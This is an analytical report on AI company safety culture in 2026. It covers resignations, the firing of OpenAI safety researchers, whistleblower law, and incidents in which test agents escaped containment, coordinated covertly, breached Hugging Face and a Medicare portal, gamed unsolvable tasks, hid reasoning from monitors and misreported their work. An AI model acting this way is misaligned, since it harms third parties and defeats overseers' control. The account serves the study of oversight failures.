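Two more researchers left in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic. He planned to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of a specific unsafe decision, so it is hard to say what the company could have changed in response. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its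 general promise to pause, but there is no evidence of a connection.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after two years because it was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained her decision in The New York Times. KFGO quotes her concern about "a potential for manipulating users". She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that a company that earns money from advertising would be tempted to use that information. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. OpenAI continued testing the advertisements after she left.

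Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers softened this in public. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reported that he also said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept his job. Hubinger's agreement makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

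Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and offered to accept embedded evaluators. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credited Coxon's resignation with drawing attention to AI safety. The resignation probably made the issue more urgent, but earlier events also contributed. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, more than a thousand AI employees had called for a slowdown that month, and an outside report on the attack had appeared in late August. Coxon said this report had shocked him.

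These resignations are weak evidence of how well resigning works as a way to change a company's practice. The press covers people who resign publicly, so nobody knows how many left quietly over safety or what their employers did next. The clearest changes followed Leike's and Coxon's departures, but their companies were already in trouble for other reasons. Hitzig criticised a product that OpenAI expected to make money from, and OpenAI kept it.

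### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Companies can also force critics out, or appear to. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack.

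The background was a dispute over how much of a model's reasoning people should be able to read. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of rule-breaking. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of this reasoning. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and then worked on a similar one. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his version with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

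On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

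According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a statement in which the company referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and said that it tolerated good-faith mistakes. The researchers deny leaking anything and say that each of them heard a different reason and that nobody gave them a written explanation.

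| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared company secrets | Unapproved use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals |
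| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported the mistake at once | The access itself was not the problem |

Both sides agree that the researchers used Signal for some of this contact and that Wang had access to the executive's email. They disagree about whether any of the three mishandled confidential information and whether their views on safety influenced the decision to fire them. OpenAI gave no specifics when it defended the dismissals, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted, so outsiders cannot settle either question. The disappearing messages make this harder still, because they could have cleared or incriminated the researchers.

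The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks the reasons given for the dismissals look like pretexts, because they were weak and different for each person (Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). A real leak investigation that uncovered several breaches could also explain why the dismissals were simultaneous and the reasons differed. But even an honest investigation tends to focus on people who talk to outsiders, who on a safety team include those working with auditors.

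OpenAI has fired other staff for disputed reasons. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, saying he had leaked information. By Aschenbrenner's account, which Zvi relates in *OpenAI #8*, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing confidential details, and the only passage OpenAI pointed to was about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to offer erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The number of such cases justifies more scrutiny, but it does not show who was right in any of them.

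### Can a justified dismissal still silence people?

On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also wrote that if conduct "considered normal last month" could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told staff that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside assessors and preserving the ability to monitor models.

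The claim about fear rests on what colleagues told the three fired employees, who have an obvious interest in having it believed. But it could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them. A just culture depends on people knowing beforehand what they can safely report. Employees who know only that three people lost their jobs after talking to outsiders cannot tell which part of their conduct was forbidden. A cautious employee would avoid all of it, including contact that OpenAI wants.

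OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to publish details from a leak investigation or a personnel file, but it could give each researcher a written explanation and let someone outside management check the evidence. It could also adopt the clear rules that Korbak wants for contact between staff and auditors. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the letter as saying that the researchers' outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". Written rules would have made that claim easier to check.

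### The case for secrecy

A leak about an AI model can do harm even when the leaker means well. If the report about Astra was accurate, rivals learned from it that a technique could make models both stronger and harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused" but said he was worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. The leak may therefore have warned the public of a danger while also encouraging other companies to copy the technique.

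Companies that welcome outside assessors also keep some secrets from them. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its employees', but told employees not to share the internal designs of its models because of the high risk of leaks. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's head of safety research wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, later wrote to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and released data on only one week.

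How much secrecy a company loses depends on whom it tells. Suppose 50 employees know about a design and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, so the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. Telling five outside evaluators who are just as careful raises it to about 42%, which is a small added risk if they might catch a serious fault. Evaluators who work with several rivals could do more damage, since they might unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another. This is a reason for strict confidentiality terms more than for keeping evaluators out.

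Whether secrecy is justified also depends on what a warning has to reveal. David Robinson's case against trial and error, which he published when he left OpenAI, did not depend on any secret design. There is a strong argument for keeping details secret if they would help someone build or steal a dangerous model, but only a weak one for concealing whether a company skipped a test or ignored its own staff. Companies also want to protect designs for commercial reasons, so an outsider who hears only that something is "sensitive" cannot tell whether the concern is safety or business.

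### More than a thousand signatures

A company can easily replace one employee who criticises it, but not a thousand. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. They called for an international effort to make it possible to slow development so that safety research could keep up. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers the day after it appeared. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Only eleven current and former OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier.

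The growth suggests that concern had become much more common or much safer to express, but the letters are not directly comparable. The Right to Warn signers accused their employers of silencing them and demanded rights that would limit the companies' power. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for coordination across the industry, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Signing a letter that one's employer supports takes less courage. The companies also risked little by endorsing it, because it did not commit either of them to slow down alone. Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", lost her job less than three months later. OpenAI says the reasons had nothing to do with her views.

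Wiblin argues that staff pressure works partly because companies fear losing talent and being unable to hire more. The strongest example at OpenAI is the November 2023 revolt, in which employees brought Altman back by protesting his removal and credibly threatening to leave. But they used their power to reverse a decision by the board, which was responsible for oversight, so staff power does not always favour caution. Many of them also had equity whose value depended on the company surviving.

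### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests.

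The sources gave two technical reasons. First, in reinforcement learning a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests, so a more capable model can find ways to earn the reward by cheating or getting around safeguards. Second, the most advanced models had started to conceal their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the monitors, which is the danger Balesni and Greenblatt had wanted companies to guard against.

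Staff disagreed about the remedy. Some thought researchers could solve these problems, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

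Anthropic's reply is a good objection to treating internal use as a remedy, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released. Neither reply included a date or test result that outsiders could use to check whether the company was being careful enough.

The report shows that the debate exists at both companies, but not how many employees hold each view. Its two dozen sources are a small part of the workforce, and worried employees have more reason to call a journalist. Inc. Russia pointed out that nobody outside the companies can judge the scale of the danger while the models' characteristics remain secret. Employees would need to give more detail to someone able to check it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said that the public deserved to hear from employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly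 Warn*. The law partly determines whether they could do that without losing their jobs.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

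Under SB 53, a developer may not punish these employees for reporting safety concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and inform directors of reports at least once a quarter. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

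The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive also makes it lawful to reveal a trade secret if the disclosure meets the directive's conditions and is necessary to expose the breach.

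| Whom an employee tells | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own reporting channel | Protected | Protected |
| A public authority | Protected for the state attorney general and federal authorities | Protected for the designated authorities |
| An outside evaluator such as METR | Not protected | Protected only if the evaluator runs an official reporting channel |
| The press or the public | Not protected | Protected if official reports brought no proper response, if danger is imminent, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or be useless |

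SB 53 leaves out contractors and most ordinary engineers, though general California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 would probably cover safety researchers like Korbak, Balesni and Wang if they reported a specific catastrophic danger to their superiors. It would not cover messages to METR or Greenblatt, the kind of contact OpenAI investigated. The EU directive would give them little protection unless their work fell under European law, and most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research staff work in the United States.

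Both laws also work best when a company has broken a rule, but many of the concerns in this section are about decisions that broke no rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would widen this gap. According to Wiblin, it would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, which are among the main duties a whistleblower could accuse a company of breaching under SB 53. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws.

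SB 53 would do little to help the tester at Linden, the invented company that ignored an odd result. One opened folder is not a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and Linden violated the act only if it failed to follow its published framework or misled the public about the risk. She could report the result through Linden's anonymous channel, but if her manager guessed who wrote the report, she would mostly have to rely on Linden's promise not to retaliate.

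## What did the unauthorised agent actions of 2026 reveal about the companies' safety practice?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computer environment, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and copied private data. The attack led OpenAI to search its records for similar behaviour, and several smaller cases at OpenAI and its rivals came to light. Dated accounts of these cases describe what people inside the companies noticed, whom they told and what they changed.

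Two interpretations each fit part of this record. One is that staff under production pressure gradually stopped treating odd agent behaviour as a warning, as NASA did with damaged O-rings, because they had seen so much of it without serious harm. The other is that the companies met a new kind of failure and learned from it quickly.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI gave its own account in August 2026 in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, but they had found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service.

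| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no wider response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The internal service had failed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter rules and told its maker about the flaw |
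| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data were safe |
| 19 July | Another alarm went off, about activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face passwords and keys turned up among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next |

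The agents got back onto the internet within about a day of the restart and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI identified the agents as its own a week after the attack ended, 23 days after the first alarm and about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw the behaviour. By then, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

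Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI partly accepts this and wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to attack systems, so suspicious activity during one is not surprising. OpenAI does not say how many other alarms its staff handled in those weeks. If there were 300, the few that mattered would have stood out much less at the time than they do in a table.

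The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. Two days earlier, responders had found that someone or something had taken over a service the agents used. They fixed the flaws they knew about and let the tests continue, and the agents found another flaw. Under a rule like SUBSAFE's, the people who wanted to restart would have had to show that the agents could not get out some other way.

One team had seen the message board in May and responders had seen it in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about it or understand why it mattered. This is close to what Vaughan called structural secrecy. In Westrum's terms, staff responded to each warning with a local repair.

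### Causes in the test and its supervision

OpenAI traced the attack partly to the test. Some tasks had no legitimate solution, which gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI checked after the attack and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than its public products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in.

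Training had made this worse. During one of the training runs behind the main model, the model probed its surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more and more often, and was sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI discovered the trend only when it went back through the records.

OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning, but mostly for the coding agents its own staff worked with. It estimates that the monitoring it was running by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

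OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. It had switched some of them off for the test to measure everything the models could do. Outsiders were therefore less protected from OpenAI's unreleased models than customers were from its public ones, because the company relied on the test environment to contain the unreleased models. Its safety framework likewise required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical.

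OpenAI promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who may stop an experiment or approve its restart. It was still settling these questions in August, so its supervision in June probably lacked clear rules on them.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to study the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

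OpenAI was generous in some ways. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. It gave them around 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and they spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They could not read so much material in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse most of it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

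The terms focused the investigation on the agents rather than the company. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions concerned the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, and did not ask how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the removals they had marked.

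OpenAI's own report has much the same gap, because the company postponed its review of how staff respond to such incidents. Neither report explains why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. Someone at OpenAI may have an answer as revealing as Robert Lund's testimony about *Challenger*.

METR later called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be allowed to run the models and study their training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Wijk and colleagues had been unable to run the main model. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

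OpenAI's description of the main model also changed. In July the company said it had not yet released the model, which it called "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). In August it described the model as a research prototype, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had never meant to release. The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that companies should be free to correct their accounts as long as they date and explain the corrections.

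The difference matters for the first reading because a launch date can put pressure on the people testing a future product, but no customers were waiting for a research prototype.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI searched its records of billions of test and training runs and found that, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an agent researching medical spending had got into non-public parts of a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

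The agent entered the site on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. OpenAI sent its message to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later.

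OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI's delay in warning people caused more anger than the breach. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned to warn people even when it had only partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

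In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found its connection to the attack. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, gone to law enforcement, and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so OpenAI could not have stayed silent for long. In the Australian case, nobody else knew, and OpenAI took four weeks or more to disclose the incident.

OpenAI's email to Australia also counts in its favour, because the company reported a failure that it could probably have hidden. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

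The Australian government was also slow to share bad news internally. Services Australia took the website offline on 15 September, but the prime minister's office heard nothing until 19 September. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach.

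### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests that staff had configured wrongly. The cases dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had published harmful software, which ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

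At least three months therefore passed between the earliest breach and the announcement, longer than the delay in the Medicare case. Either Anthropic's monitoring missed the breach at the time, or somebody noticed it and the company failed to pass on the warning properly. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for breaches, or at least to announce them. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

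A wrong setting is an ordinary mistake, and James Reason's approach would be to ask why one was enough to let an agent attack strangers. Both companies had relied heavily on the test environment to contain their agents and had not checked well enough what would happen if it failed.

An outside testing firm was involved in the incidents at Meta and Google. According to Dubach, OpenAI has mentioned separate incidents involving the security company Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When two organisations share a test, the developer may assume that the testing firm has secured the environment, while the firm assumes that the developer would have warned it about a model able to escape. Widder and Nafus found the same problem in AI supply chains.

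### Work that the companies stopped

Both OpenAI and Anthropic halted valuable work in the following months.

| When | Company | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| From 19 July | OpenAI | The cybersecurity test, and by 25 July all training and use of the research model behind the attack |
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| Reported on 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and its riskier training environments for several weeks |
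| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Anthropic also reassigned about 150 engineers in response. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that the share of its computing power devoted to making models behave as intended had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". It was spending more than $500,000 a day on searching old records for further incidents.

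The pauses are weaker evidence of the companies' attitudes than the same decisions would have been in May, when only OpenAI's staff knew that its agents were getting onto the internet. When the companies paused, reporters, customers and several governments were watching, so carrying on as before would have hurt them too. Still, the pauses required real sacrifices, and a company that cared only about appearances could have done less.

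### The same failure in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got past a network restriction during a training run and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted similar work with its most capable models for 11 days.

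An agent still got out after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its network. But the company noticed far sooner than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm that led staff to stop the test. OpenAI also stopped the run faster than in July, when it took about five and a half hours after the alarm.

Even so, it seems to have far exceeded its own new 30-minute limit for dealing with serious alarms, if the September alarm counted as one.

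OpenAI's dependence on monitoring is also a problem because, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out, Astra, which OpenAI released that same month, was harder to monitor. Monitoring was the safeguard that worked best in September, but it may work less well on newer models.

### One model shelved, the next released

OpenAI also turned the July attack into a test for later models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in public products, went beyond the permitted target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

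But in a different test, AISI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack software suppliers in a simulation when it hadn't been asked to. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. Only OpenAI's result would reassure someone who wanted to release the model, but both results can be true, because Astra may have learned to avoid the failure OpenAI had already seen without becoming more careful in general.

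OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not pass the company's own tests. It was better at finishing difficult work, but it sometimes went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI cancelled the release and planned to investigate why the model had got worse (Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

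OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that production pressure does not decide everything at the company. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* noted that the cancellation came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a new model. OpenAI was also facing a Senate hearing that week and a request from Florida's attorney general for a court order against new releases, so scrutiny may have contributed to the decision.

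Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on a general index at a lower price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by describing the quality of the models' work and their lower cost.

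OpenAI classed the new model as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that it was also the company's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters.

Seven weeks may have been enough to correct the faults in GPT-6.1, since OpenAI had planned to keep training the same underlying model. OpenAI may also have judged the new model more leniently because its rivals had moved ahead. Comparing the two models on the same tests of honesty and obedience to limits would help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", so the company examined at least one kind of dishonesty before release. But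 Jain's comments about GPT-6.1, as the press reported them, included no scores, so outsiders have little to compare the new results with.

### Drift or fast learning?

OpenAI's conduct up to 7 July looks more like drift. Its staff saw agents cross the same boundary several times, repaired what had broken and carried on. Of the four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues describe, the evidence here best supports structural secrecy, because people at three levels of the company each knew something different.

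There is less evidence that production pressure played a part. Neither report shows that a deadline influenced the restart, and if the main model was only a research prototype, there may not have been one. OpenAI's staff also had only about six weeks between the first sighting and the restart to get used to the agents' behaviour, while NASA had more than four years to get used to damaged O-rings. OpenAI says the behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, so nobody was clearly responsible for it. If so, the problem was more that OpenAI had not yet set a standard for such behaviour than that it had gradually relaxed one.

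OpenAI's actions after 20 July look more like learning. Most of the changes it made from July to September pass the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, because they followed safety findings and made the rules stricter, even when that helped rivals. The much faster alarm in September shows that at least one change worked.

But OpenAI learned quickly only after its agents had harmed someone else. The events of May and June were near misses that did little harm, and OpenAI could have learned much of the same from them. High-reliability organisations try to learn from such events. The crew of the *Carl Vinson* sent aircraft ashore because one tool was missing, although nothing had gone wrong yet. A company that changes only after an accident will learn too late if the first accident is a catastrophe, which was David Robinson's objection to trial and error.

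Anthropic's record fits the same pattern, with breaches from April onwards and large changes only in the summer. There is less evidence about what its staff knew in between, so it is harder to say whether they ignored warnings or never received any.

OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had responded to the early signals. If it publishes that review, outsiders could learn whether the people on call on 27 June believed they needed proof of danger to stop a test.

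## Do companies that worry more behave more carefully, or does competition decide?

The leaders of AI companies disagree about how dangerous their products are, but their companies compete for many of the same customers, staff and investors. If attitudes decide how carefully a company works, the companies that worry most should have the best safety practice, whereas if competition decides, worried and unworried companies should behave much alike. The evidence partly supports both explanations. Companies with more worried leaders mostly get better safety ratings, but the best-rated companies have also weakened their promises.

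### Who worries and who gets good grades

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Leaders at six of the companies have made their views on AI's worst risks fairly clear.

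| Company | Stated concern | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman signed it too | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | So did Demis Hassabis | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity | 1.32 | D+ |
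| xAI | Elon Musk signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the strongest models | 0.65 | F |
| Mistral | Its leaders play down the risk, according to the institute | 0.33 | F |

Apart from xAI, this is what one would expect if worry made companies more careful. Musk's stated worry is close to Amodei's. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk put the chance of it destroying humanity at about 20%. Yet the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

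Six companies are too few to establish a pattern. The top three also attract a lot of scrutiny and can afford large safety teams. The grades partly measure attitude itself, not just its effect on practice, because one indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. The other three companies are Chinese: Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47). The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety.

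A decision that loses a company money is better evidence of how careful it is than a grade. Anthropic was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. But when pressed on Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model. He added that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic gave up a contract to keep a limit on its model's use, but it could not see how the military used the model within that limit.

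### What the graders can see

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Each expert on the panel graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the grades for the six areas. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but the panel had a new member and two indicators were new, so a change this small may mean little.

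This method may reward companies more for publishing information than for being careful. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, and one of those gives marks just for returning the survey. The five companies that returned it took the first five places, though this may be partly because careful companies are more willing to answer. xAI failed to return it for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth place to seventh.

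If we leave out information sharing and average the letter grades for the other five areas, the same four companies stay on top, in the same order. But several of those areas also depend on what companies publish. Current harms probably depends on it least, since the experts looked at models' results on outside tests, among other things. Meta got a D− there, below the C− of both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so its fourth place seems to be partly due to what it publishes.

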